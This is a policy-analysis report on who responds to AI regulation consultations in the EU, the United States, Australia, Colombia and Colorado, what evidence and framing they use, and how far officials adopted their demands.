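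The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, analysed the replies for the Commission's AI Office. Industry sent 47.2% of the almost 400 replies, and citizens sent 5.74%. Excluding citizens, industry's share was 50%. In 2020, individuals had sent a third of the responses. The later consultation again covered the biometric practices that had worried them, but its questions were about the wording of a law that had already been adopted. CEPS cautioned against treating the replies as representative.

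Respondents asked the Commission to define the technical terms more clearly and to avoid accidentally covering ordinary software. They also wanted concrete examples of banned and permitted uses of emotion recognition, social scoring and live biometric identification. The Commission published both sets of guidelines in the first week of February 2025, a few days after the bans began to apply. The guidelines contain many examples and exclude basic data processing, simple prediction systems and some mathematical optimisation from the definition of an AI system.

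The guidelines therefore gave respondents much of what they had asked for, but the effect of the replies is harder to establish. The Act's preamble already distinguished AI from simpler traditional software, and any official writing guidelines would have included examples. The CEPS analysis appeared in May 2025, three months after the guidelines, too late for outsiders to use it to check or challenge a draft.

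The Commission consulted again in June and July 2025, this time on guidelines for deciding whether a system is high-risk. The Act required it to issue them by 2 February 2026, but it missed the deadline.

### Who asked for the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package in two parts. One would amend the AI Act, and the other would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies and the duties to report cybersecurity incidents.

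Demands for such a proposal had been building for more than a year. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, criticised the burden of EU digital rules in a 2024 report on competitiveness. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, but the Commission said there would be no pause. On the day before the proposal, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for looser digital rules at a summit in Berlin and echoed the technology industry's demands, according to European Newsroom, a joint service of European news agencies.

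Reactions to the proposal were predictably divided. Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework* reported that CCIA Europe, whose members include Google and Amazon, wanted a more ambitious review. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the Parliament, welcomed the package. Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the AI Act, blamed American pressure.

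### Four weeks of consultation

The public could respond to a call for evidence that closed on 14 October 2025, about four weeks after it opened and five weeks before the proposal. The European Commission said the call followed extensive engagement, including public consultations on its data strategy, its strategy for AI uptake and its review of cybersecurity law. According to a commentary on Euronews, those three consultations drew 718 responses.

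Those 718 responses are weak support for the omnibus because they came from consultations on other plans. People worried about privacy had little reason to answer a consultation on how industry could adopt AI faster. The call for evidence on the omnibus also gave them little warning of changes to the GDPR. In September, the same commentary criticised the planned omnibus for leaving GDPR reform, "the elephant in the room", untouched. Two months later, the Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data, on which the whole law depends.

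The call also framed the subject as simplification. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, promised "less paperwork, fewer overlaps and less complex rules for companies". Opponents spent much of their effort disputing that word. The German consumer federation called its answer *Digital Omnibus: Simplification Yes – Deregulation No* (2025). The digital rights network EDRi said in its *Consultation response to the European Commission’s call for evidence* (2025) that the Commission was deregulating and risked dismantling protections for fundamental rights. Few people would defend duplicate paperwork, so critics had to show that a rule was not paperwork before they could defend it.

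The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, reported that a European Trade Union Institute study found the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used the right to see their data to defend their rights as workers. A full assessment could have examined such effects beforehand. The European Ombudsman criticised similar omissions in other urgent proposals. In April 2026, the Commission adopted something close to a single short call for evidence as its normal practice.

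Campaigners argue that industry filled the gap. *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the proposal article by article with the positions of large technology companies. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), the two groups found that seven of the eight major changes they examined closely matched what the companies and their lobby groups wanted.

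Seven out of eight is a high score for preference attainment, but the campaigners chose the eight changes and had reason to choose ones that industry liked. Many of the demands were also old and widely shared, and the Commission may have acted on Draghi's report or on pressure from Berlin and Paris, both of which favoured similar changes. The Good Lobby's phrase about skipped consultations also goes a little too far, because the Commission did hold a call for evidence, though it was short and nobody reading it could have predicted the most important change.

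### The AI part became law

Most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so the Parliament and the Council dealt with that part first. The Parliament approved that part on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave its final approval later that month. The table shows the old dates and the new ones, which Şeker (2026) reported in *AB, yüksek riskli yapay zeka kurallarını erteledi*.

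| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems on the Act's list of uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National test environments for AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI tools that create sexual images without consent | – | 2 December 2026 |

Companies had asked for a two-year pause and got 16 months for listed uses and 12 months for products. The main official reason for the delay was that harmonised standards were not ready. These are technical documents that tell a company how to meet the Act's requirements, and a company that follows them counts as compliant. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October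 2026). The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

Without the standards, even a company that wanted to comply would have struggled to show that it had. Supporters of strict rules therefore had a weaker case against the delay than against other parts of the package. But the delay also hurts people outside the industry. For most of 2027, job applicants whom recruitment software rejects unfairly will not have the Act's protections.

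The Commission's proposal did not include the new ban on tools that undress people in photographs. The Parliament and the Council added it after users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of such images around the start of 2026. They also cut the extra time existing AI services had to start marking their output as artificial, from six months to three.

Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that industry found the wider simplification drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the AI Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, and she called the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave Brussels more time. The omnibus therefore helped companies that wanted a delay but not those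 that wanted lighter duties, because most of the duties will still take effect.

### The data part is still under negotiation

The Commission proposed that information should not necessarily count as personal data just because someone could use it to identify a person. Under the change, the GDPR would cover less pseudonymised data, in which companies have replaced names with codes, so more of it would be available for developing AI. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, technology and business lobby groups welcomed the idea, while the EU's data protection authorities said it went "far beyond a technical amendment" and created loopholes.

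The member states sided with the authorities. They had opposed the new definition since February 2026, and on 21 October the Council agreed a position that keeps the old one, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The change that mattered most to many of the lobby groups has therefore failed its first serious test. Laurer and Seidl also give officials a large part in their account of how the GDPR stayed strict. The authorities differed from other respondents because the Commission has to consult them on such proposals and the member states have to work with them afterwards.

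Businesses did better on AI training. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the Council would let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so, a legal ground already in the GDPR. People would keep the right to object. The Council also wants data protection authorities to issue guidance on pseudonymisation, partly to make training easier.

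On cookies, the Commission had proposed letting people set their tracking preferences once, for example in their browser, and requiring websites to respect them. According to Rudl, this was the only part of the package that civil society groups welcomed. Germany and France opposed it, warning of harm to the European economy, and the Council rejected it. The Council would instead keep the present rules and add exceptions to the consent requirement, including one for measuring audiences, much as Britain did in 2025. Some cookie banners would disappear, but websites could track people more easily in some cases.

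Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Germany had called for lighter regulation, but it is troubled by the lack of the impact assessment it wanted before the cookie rules were changed. The Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, also complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was retreating from simplifying the GDPR.

The Council cannot start negotiating with the Parliament until MEPs agree on their own position, which they had planned to do in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful because MEPs have paused their talks over a split within the EPP, according to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*. Nordic business organisations have published seven amendments they want added to the text.

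## Who answers AI consultations in the United States and elsewhere, and what evidence do they bring?

The European Commission's consultations on AI led to a law, so outsiders could compare its text with what each group had asked for. American officials have more often asked for comments to write reports, plans and guidance, and in many cases no binding text followed. Tran and colleagues therefore studied an earlier stage by examining the sources that commenters cite to persuade officials. They wanted to know whether comments give industry the kind of control that Wagner calls information capture.

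### What commenters cite

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "open model weights". From 208 results they kept 40 dockets at ten agencies that dealt closely with AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. Of the 13,698 comments, the researchers had to request 146 under freedom of information law. After removing duplicates and anything under two pages, they had 2,664 left. Firms, counted separately from trade bodies, were the largest group, with 709.

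They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to find every sentence with a link, footnote or reference attached. To check the results, they marked up 101 comments by hand. The model found 90% of the sentences they had marked, and 82% of the sentences it picked out were correct. They sorted the 26,540 cited sources using fixed rules, database searches, a second language model and manual checks. Websites made up 54% of the sources, research articles 20%, government documents 19% and legal sources 6%.

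A language model also gave each organisation an official industry code, which determined its group. In a check of 100 organisations, it chose the right code for 84. The groups are probably more accurate, because a software company given the wrong code can still be correctly grouped as a firm.

Longer comments contain more citations, so a simple count would mostly reflect comment length. Tran and colleagues used a regression that adjusts for length, for organisations that comment repeatedly, and for dockets that attract more citations than others. A firm's comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university's comment of the same length cited 2.40 times as many, or nearly ten.

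The table gives each group's citations as a multiple of the figure for firms. "Advocacy groups" here means all the civil society organisations in the study. A dagger marks a multiple that does not differ reliably from 1.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59† | 1.19† |
| Advocacy groups | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
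| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84† |
| Trade bodies | 1.67 | 1.13† | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The top four groups did not differ reliably in how many sources they cited, but they cited different kinds. Universities cited research and government bodies cited government documents, while advocacy groups cited all kinds of sources. Trade bodies cited no more research than firms did but over three times as many legal sources, a difference that counting the two together would have hidden. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which firms write informally and their associations make the legal case.

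Preprints, papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9% of the research cited. The share ranged from 26% for trade bodies to 51% for advocacy groups, but these differences disappeared once the researchers allowed for comment length and individual organisations' habits. Of the 921 different preprints, 401 later passed peer review. Officials who accepted only peer-reviewed work would therefore have excluded about two-fifths of the research, much of which was probably sound but too recent to have been reviewed.

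Tran and colleagues found no difference between firms and other groups in how much they cited themselves. They had expected firms to do so more, because Kathrin Lauber and colleagues had found that food companies did in public health consultations. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 56% cited their own organisation's work at least once. Thirty-eight commenters produced 55% of all the self-citations, and these were 13 advocacy groups, ten firms, nine universities and six trade bodies.

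Tran and colleagues write that business commenters most often refer to their own research, but their figures support only the narrower claim that firms relied more on preprints than universities did when citing their own work. Universities cited their own research 462 times and firms only 117 times. Preprints, which no outside reviewer had approved, made up 64% of the firms' self-citations and 39% of the universities'.

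### Does this rule out information capture?

Tran and colleagues doubt that public comments alone let industry capture AI policy, because firms cite less than other organisations in comments of equal length and do not cite more technical literature. They think any risk in the comments comes from the few organisations of every kind that repeatedly cite themselves. They add that firms have large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

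One objection is that comparing comments of equal length ignores volume, which is how information capture works. In the regression, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations, so a firm would cite about as many sources as a university if it wrote twice as much. The study's raw counts are a partial answer to this objection. Firms cited 748 research works, universities 1,146 and advocacy groups 1,302. Firms and trade bodies supplied only 31% of the research that organisations cited, so they did not overwhelm officials with studies.

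Companies may have supplied other information that the citation count misses. A company that describes its own test results without a footnote adds nothing to its count, and a technical report on its website is classed as a website, just as a news story is. The researchers also excluded reports that commenters attached to their submissions. A citation count would barely reflect reliance like that of British officials on Waymo's crash figures. A firm can also gain an advantage by withholding what it knows, which a docket does not show.

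The counts also do not show why a commenter cited a source. A commenter may cite a paper to attack it, and Tran and colleagues did not examine the context. They nevertheless borrow two labels from the political scientist Roger Pielke. They call the advocacy groups "honest brokers", which use evidence to widen the choice of policies, and the firms "issue advocates", which use it to push one policy. These labels are guesses about motives based on the length of the reference lists. A campaign group can cite fifty sources that all favour the same rule, and the researchers acknowledge that their data do not record which options a comment supports.

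The firms' thin citations are still awkward for them because many technology companies call for "evidence-based" AI policy. Tran and colleagues think such calls can be a way to delay regulation. Companies that want officials to wait for evidence could submit more of it themselves.

### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

President Trump's January 2025 order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI gave officials 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments from 6 February to 15 March and published 10,068 of them in April. Tran and colleagues downloaded comments from the site where these were published, so this request probably accounts for most of their 13,698 comments and most of the short ones they removed.

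Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of the submissions closely. Sixteen came from large technology companies, 11 from universities, advocacy groups and think tanks, six from industry associations, five from smaller technology companies, four from venture capital investors and their association, and three from companies outside technology. They also used a Gemini model to classify every submission by type of respondent and by the two of six "worldviews" that fitted it best. The worldviews included "accelerationist", which favours speed and little regulation, and "safety advocate", which puts catastrophic risks first.

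Before choosing Gemini, the researchers compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on about 99% of the respondent types and 85% of the worldviews. That shows the labels were fairly stable, but both models can make the same mistake, and the researchers describe correcting only a few labels by hand.

The researchers counted 16 submissions from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "Civil Society", and discarded another 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Civil society sent 97% of the comments they kept, but the researchers put almost everyone else into that category. It covers private individuals, universities and governments, but also every trade association, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and large companies outside technology, such as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase. A business share comparable with the 46% of organisations in the American request on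 open-weight models therefore cannot be calculated from these figures.

The respondents chose to write, some as part of a campaign, so the comments are not the representative snapshot of American opinion that Carvão and colleagues call them. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical letters from the duplicates they removed, one from an animation artist and one from a small business owner. Both object to the copyright exemptions that OpenAI and Google had requested. Copyright was also the main theme of 463 civil society comments to which the model could assign only one worldview. Many of these described AI training as theft, and some called for a halt to further development.

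### Where businesses disagreed

The close reading shows more about business than the counts do. Nearly all the companies wanted the United States to lead in AI. Many also wanted public support for infrastructure and a single federal standard in place of different state laws. They disagreed about most other issues.

| Question | One position | Another position |
|---|---|---|
| How much should government ask of developers? | OpenAI, Meta and Amazon stressed speed and the removal of obstacles | Microsoft, IBM and Intel also wanted light rules, but stressed documentation, testing and voluntary standards |
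| Should security testing be compulsory? | Most firms that discussed testing preferred voluntary schemes | Anthropic wanted required tests if evidence shows critical national security risks |
| Should anyone be able to download model weights? | Meta and IBM said openness helps safety and American influence | Anthropic wanted export restrictions on certain weights |
| What do smaller companies need? | Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz wanted protection from compliance costs and liability | Workday and ServiceNow, which sell business software, supported voluntary federal standards |

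These positions follow the companies' business models fairly closely. Microsoft and IBM sell to banks and hospitals, which will not buy a system they cannot defend to their own regulators, so some documentation helps sales. Venture capital investors own stakes in many small firms, for which the same paperwork is a large share of costs. Industry associations mostly sided with the established companies over the investors. The companies rarely mentioned discrimination by algorithms, while the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights asked for regular audits for bias.

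The White House published the plan in July 2025, a month after Carvão and colleagues finished their analysis. The plan contains much of what businesses agreed on, including faster permits for data centres. Companies got less than they had asked for on state laws, because the plan advised agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money but did not override those rules.

The plan gave something to each side where companies disagreed. It encouraged open-weight models, as Meta and IBM had wanted. It also proposed government evaluations of the most advanced models for security risks and stricter enforcement of chip export controls, both of which suited Anthropic. However, the evaluations would be voluntary for developers.

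The plan left out copyright, the subject of so many individual comments. It did not require audits for bias, and instead told the government's standards institute to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. A preference attainment score would therefore be high for business and low for artists and civil rights groups. But the January order had made removing barriers the purpose of the plan before anyone commented, and the plan does not trace its recommendations to particular submissions. The comments may have affected details such as the treatment of open weights, though they probably had little effect on the plan's overall direction.

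### Australia and Colombia

Aaronson and Moreno compared the American request on open-weight models with consultations in Australia and Colombia. Australia's industry department published a discussion paper on responsible AI in June 2023 and took comments for two months. Colombia's science ministry consulted on a draft "roadmap" for ethical and sustainable AI in early 2024. The table uses their counts, with a dash because Colombia counted the whole private sector together.

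| Respondent | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 (36%) | 1 (1%) |
| Firms | 106 (24%) | 18 (25%) |
| Trade associations | 30 (7%) | – |
| Universities and research bodies | 66 (15%) | 42 (58%) |
| Non-profits | 65 (15%) | 3 (4%) |
| Public bodies | 5 (1%) | 8 (11%) |
| Others | 14 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| *Total* | *447* | *73* |

Excluding individuals, businesses sent 136 of the 286 submissions to Australia's consultation, or 48%. The share was 46% for the American request and 44% for the European Commission's White Paper on AI. The three consultations asked different questions, but businesses made up nearly the same share of the organisations that replied to each, while the number of individuals varied far more.

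Colombia looks different partly because its form asked people about their own work, ethnicity, sex and any disability. A professor who answered for herself would count as academia in Colombia but probably as an individual in the United States. The Colombian consultation still mostly reached specialists. Four-fifths of respondents listed education, research and innovation as an area of expertise.

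The ministry also gave people very little time to respond. It released the draft two days before the nine-day consultation opened on 29 January 2024, and closed the form on 6 February. It did not attach the draft to its announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry posted about the consultation on social media on 1 February, with five days left. Researchers found that an extra month made only a modest difference to responses in Norway, but the consultations they compared lasted weeks or months.

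Australia did more to reach people. Besides inviting written comments, officials held a virtual town hall for 345 people and eleven roundtables for another 204, so more people attended the events than sent the 447 published submissions. The government did not say who attended. Aaronson and Moreno also point to a royal commission's report, released during the consultation, on "Robodebt", an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The scandal may have made Australians more willing to write about AI.

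### What officials did with the answers

Colombia received 73 replies to its consultation and published its final roadmap on 12 February 2024, six days after the consultation closed. That was enough time to read every reply but hardly enough to reconsider a national plan. The ministry said the comments had improved the roadmap, and later told Aaronson and Moreno by email that its technical team had carefully analysed them. But the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes.

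Australia's interim response, in January 2024, summarized the submissions and matched their concerns to planned measures. For instance, submissions had asked for specialist oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group that worked until September 2024 to design safeguards for AI. The government also responded to individual suggestions, including those from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous member of the public.

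In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for public comments on open-weight models before reporting on them in July 2024. On 21 March, six days before the comment period closed, the agency's head, Alan Davidson, said in a speech that it had "listened to concerns", but he did not say what they were. According to Aaronson and Moreno, the report acknowledged the request for comment but did not show how the replies had influenced it.

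Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was responsive, because none changed its policy in light of the comments. That seems harsh on Australia, which consulted before choosing a policy and so had no earlier version to change. In the American case, the lack of an explanation does not prove that officials ignored the comments. The agency advised against restricting open weights for the time being, which is broadly what the anonymous commenters wanted. They may have influenced the agency, or it may have agreed with them from the start, and the report could have explained which.

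Canada may soon offer a further comparison. Aaronson and Moreno left it out of theirs because, they said, it did not publish comments, for privacy reasons. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) invited views from 23 July to 23 September on subjects such as labelling AI-generated content and tracking AI agents. The government said it might post submissions online and use AI tools to process them, and it promised a "What We Heard" report.

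### Colorado's successive drafts

American states have gone further than the federal government in writing binding AI rules. Colorado's 2026 rulemaking is unusually easy to follow because officials published drafts between rounds of comment. The state passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new law omits many of the old one's most controversial elements, such as compulsory impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. It focuses on notifying people when automated technology has contributed to a decision against them. The legislature had therefore already settled the largest questions when the attorney general, who has to write the detailed rules, asked for public comments.

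According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office took informal comments until 13 July 2026 and published a draft on 11 August, which also covered a new chatbot law. People who commented by 4 September could influence a revised draft, and a hearing followed on 26 October. The office promised to post the written comments online.

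The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, wrote at every stage. It sent its *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (2026) on 13 July, before any draft existed. On the same day, the privacy advocacy group EPIC sent a joint submission (EPIC, 2026) with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. Both sides therefore had a chance to shape the first draft, although most organisations and individuals are unlikely to learn of a consultation that early.

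The most important question was when the law applies. It covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision about someone, such as refusing them a job or a loan. The August draft asked the public to choose between two standards. Under both, officials would presume in certain circumstances that the technology had influenced a decision, and the company could then try to show otherwise. Byte Back (2026), a blog on privacy law, judged that companies could avoid the law more easily under Standard 2.

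In September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (automated decision-making technology) called the draft's definitions broader than those in California, Connecticut and the GDPR. The revised draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2. Before the hearing, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed this and other revisions on the Chamber's behalf and listed its remaining objections. The table compares the Chamber's position with the October draft.

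| Issue | Chamber's position | Draft of 6 October |
|---|---|---|
| Test for material influence | Narrower than in the August draft | Standard 2, with more ways for companies to rebut the presumption |
| Right to correct data | Should not cover scores and predictions | Does not cover them |
| Right to see data | Should not include the final score | Includes the final score |
| Sources of personal data | Disclose by category | Disclose by name |
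| Listing outside holders of the data | Only the direct source, within 45 days | Every holder, within 15 days |
| Start date | At least 12 months after the final rules | 1 January 2027 |

The Chamber therefore did well on the scope of the rules and badly on disclosure and timing. Scope probably matters more, because a company the law doesn't cover doesn't have to disclose anything. But the attorney general wrote Standard 2 and included it in the August draft, so he may have favoured it before the Chamber's letter arrived in September. Crenshaw's account of the revisions may also understate what lobbyists won, because it comes from an organisation that was asking for more.

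The Chamber was unhappy with the presumption even under Standard 2. It applies when the technology's output concerns the person, the decision-maker has reviewed that output and the decision is consistent with it. If software ranks a job applicant near the bottom and a manager independently rejects her after reading the whole application, the employer would still have to rebut the presumption. Crenshaw says this "conflates correlation with causation". That is a fair description, but without the presumption the applicant would have to prove that the software mattered when the employer has all the records. Unions raised a similar problem about California's rules. The October draft accepts independent review of substantial information as grounds for rebuttal, so managers who read the application should be able to show that they did.

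The dispute about sources concerns the law's requirement that companies disclose the "types, categories, and sources" of the personal data they use. The Chamber argues that the word "categories" would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source, but one could equally argue that "sources" would be unnecessary if categories were enough. A rejected tenant who learns the name of the data broker can ask it to fix a mistake, but one who learns only that the information came from "a consumer reporting agency" doesn't know which agency to contact.

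The attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, but it did not offer a delay. Crenshaw objected that this promise does not bind future enforcement. The objection has force because the attorney general, Phil Weiser, reaches the end of his last permitted term in January 2027. However, the office had limited room to offer more because, according to Davis Polk, the law takes effect on 1 January provided the rulemaking is complete by then.

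The October hearing went much as the letters had. Technology companies, banks and other businesses pressed for changes and more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. A lawyer for EPIC testified, and EPIC and its two partners urged the attorney general to strengthen the rules. He had not yet decided on their requests or the Chamber's when the comment period ended. In November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) pointed out in *A view from DC* that companies must start complying with California's rules on automated decisions the same day Colorado's law takes effect.

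## Which arguments do different groups use, and which do officials take up?

Groups that comment on the same rule often frame it as different kinds of problem, as in Colorado's dispute over whether companies must name their data sources. Political scientists have studied thousands of documents to learn which groups choose which arguments and whether officials come to see the issue the same way.

### One liability rule, three frames

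Suppose a ministry proposes that suppliers of AI systems must compensate anyone their systems injure, even if the victim cannot prove fault. An association of start-ups responds that a firm with ten employees could not afford the insurance and would drop its product. A victims' charity writes that injured people cannot see the system's records, so they cannot prove what went wrong. An insurers' association writes that its members can price a policy only when the law settles who pays.

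All three letters could be accurate, but each gives the minister a different reason to change the draft. A minister worried about start-ups will look for an exemption for small firms, one worried about victims will want a broad definition of injury, and one who wants legal certainty will ask for precise wording and perhaps a cap on payments. A frame is different from a position. A start-up that sells to hospitals might support the rule for the insurers' reason, because hospitals want to know who pays if something goes wrong.

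Researchers could measure the framing in these letters by hand. They would define "cost", "protection" and "certainty", have two people label each sentence separately, and check how often the labels agree. In *Framing with facts*, Reber and Ingold (2026) hand-coded a sample of newspapers, farming magazines and parliamentary documents from a decade of Swiss debate about pesticides, recording what each speaker described as the causes, consequences and solutions. They then used a statistical method to group statements with similar combinations of these elements, which produced four frames: health, environment, economy and farming practice. Hand-coding captures meaning well, but it takes so long that researchers usually have to work from samples.

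A computer can instead group words that tend to appear together. Klüver and Mahoney (2015) developed text analysis for this purpose in *Measuring interest group framing strategies in public policy debates*, and the study of firms' GDPR lobbying used a similar technique. In the invented letters, the start-ups complain about the price of insurance and the insurers want clarity, but the software might put them in one frame because both write about insurance. A large language model can follow written definitions as a human coder does and read millions of comments, but researchers still have to check its labels by hand.

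The last method compares the submissions with the official text. Suppose the ministry's explanation of its draft has five paragraphs on costs, four on victims and one on legal certainty, and the final version has five, two and three. Costs got the same attention in both versions, while legal certainty gained two paragraphs and victims lost two. Someone who read only the final version would miss this and think that the start-ups had persuaded the ministry.

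### What each group argues

Spangher and colleagues used a language model to label the main concern of each claim in comments to US federal agencies. The table shows the share of each group's claims that fell under each of the six most relevant concerns.

| Group | Economic | Legal | Safety | Public health | Environment | Scientific and technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 63% | 6% | 2% | 4% | 3% | 15% |
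| Law firms | 13% | 67% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Labour unions | 30% | 3% | 39% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Expert organisations | 25% | 7% | 2% | 29% | 7% | 14% |
| Government bodies | 19% | 18% | 2% | 6% | 23% | 8% |
| Advocacy groups | 10% | 9% | 2% | 11% | 44% | 3% |
| Individuals | 7% | 5% | 1% | 20% | 35% | 0% |

Industry and law firms concentrate on costs and legal authority, which agencies have to address. Spangher and colleagues see this as large-scale confirmation of Wagner's theory of information capture, but the table does not show that officials then give way to these arguments. Law firms often write for corporate clients, so some of industry's legal arguments probably appear in the law firms' row.

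The percentages depend on which agencies are in the data. Several of the agencies with the most comments deal with land, wildlife or pollution, so advocacy groups would probably write less about the environment in a set of AI dockets. To account for this, Spangher and colleagues compared groups within the same docket, using a score that is 0 when two groups use frames in identical proportions and rises as the proportions differ. The average score was 0.18 between groups in the same docket and 0.42 across dockets. Groups therefore frame the same rule differently, but the subject of the rule also has a large effect.

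European data show more variety within business. *Framing in context* (Mahoney, Klüver and Opper, 2015) examined more than 3,000 interest groups in 44 debates on laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010 after online consultations. It distinguished economic frames from public ones, such as the environment, human rights and consumer protection. Groups that campaign for a cause used public frames significantly more often than firms and associations representing members' economic interests. Those associations used economic frames considerably more often than cause groups did, but firms did not differ significantly from cause groups in their use of economic frames.

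The researchers explain that a firm can use whatever argument suits the occasion because it has no members to satisfy. A carmaker can write about road deaths, for example, while its trade association has to write about concerns that all its members share, often cost.

In the Swiss debate, Reber and Ingold found that speakers were most likely to give evidence for the part of a frame that they emphasised most, and that they backed claims about consequences more often than claims about causes or solutions. If the same is true of consultations, officials will receive more evidence that a product does harm, or that a rule would, than evidence about which rule works best. Tran and colleagues' citation counts cannot show whether the research that advocacy groups cite concerns the harm or the remedy.

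### Changing the argument for the listener

Lobbyists can also give different officials different reasons for the same demand. Mahoney interviewed 82 people who lobbied EU institutions, and 28 of them (34%) said they did this (Baumgartner and Mahoney, 2007, *The Two Faces of Framing*). Most of the 28 varied their arguments between the Commission's departments, or between the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. Five varied them by political group within the Parliament.

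One lobbyist for information technology companies opposed a plan to make them store telecommunications data for the police. With telecoms officials, he talked frankly about jobs and money. With justice officials, he said, he would "simulate my helplessness" and say that even the technical experts had no idea how to do it. A chemicals trade association told Green MEPs that testing salt took attention away from more dangerous substances, and told left-wing MEPs about two million jobs. An environmental group on the other side of the chemicals debate also tailored its arguments, giving socialist MEPs figures on workers' health.

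The other 54 lobbyists said they kept to one message, some because they dealt with only one institution and others because they worried about looking manipulative. The real share that adjusts its arguments may be higher than 34%, since people with that worry have a reason not to tell an interviewer that they do it.

Mahoney and colleagues also found that groups used public frames much more often when the Commission's environment, justice or development department was drafting the law, but they found no such pattern for economic frames. Eising, Rasch and Rozbicka also found in *Institutions, policies, and arguments* (2015) that frames vary strongly with the context of the debate.

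Groups cannot easily adapt a written response in this way if the government publishes it, because every department and opponent can read it. Consultation records therefore probably understate how much groups adjust their arguments, and the frank conversation with the telecoms official would not appear in them.

### The questions come first

Officials frame a consultation through the questions they ask. If the ministry in the invented example asks "How could we reduce the burden of this rule on small firms?", the start-ups can answer directly, but the victims' charity has to reject the question or put its argument in the box for further comments. A researcher who then counts the arguments will find that most respondents discussed costs, and a minister may conclude that people care mainly about costs.

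Real consultations favour one side in less obvious ways, for instance through titles and chapter headings like those of the EU's 2009 and Britain's 2021 papers on data protection. Industry and campaigners each object when the questions favour the other, as Thales and Corporate Europe Observatory both did with the Commission's questions.

A detailed proposal also shapes the debate, even without a questionnaire. In the sample of 558 US dockets that Spangher and colleagues used to test language models, 44% of the claims in human comments recommended modifying the proposal, and 30% opposed it. Commenters on a typical docket addressed only 46% of the provisions. Most commenters were thus arguing about parts of the agency's text, and people who wanted the agency to deal with a different problem had little in it to comment on.

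Researchers can reduce this effect by analysing free-form letters separately from answers to set questions, and by comparing groups that answered the same paper. If the charity and the start-ups both discuss costs in response to the ministry's loaded question, the difference between their answers is more informative than the total. Officials can reduce it by asking an open question first rather than last, as the first British paper on self-driving vehicles did.

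### Which frames officials adopt

Boräng and Naurin, political scientists at the University of Gothenburg, studied how often European Commission officials and lobbyists saw an issue in the same terms. They used 144 interviews with officials and lobbyists about 55 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010. Officials were more likely to see an issue the way civil society groups did when more of the affected interests took part, because an argument about one industry's profits is harder to promote when more groups are involved.

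The more media coverage a proposal received, the more closely officials' frames matched those of business. Business dominates the coverage of EU proposals, although campaigners usually hope that publicity will help them. Business does not always have the advantage, however. At one level of coverage, a civil society group had a 46% chance of sharing the officials' frame in the statistical model, compared with 13% for a business group. These percentages are rough because the interviews included only 89 responses from interest groups.

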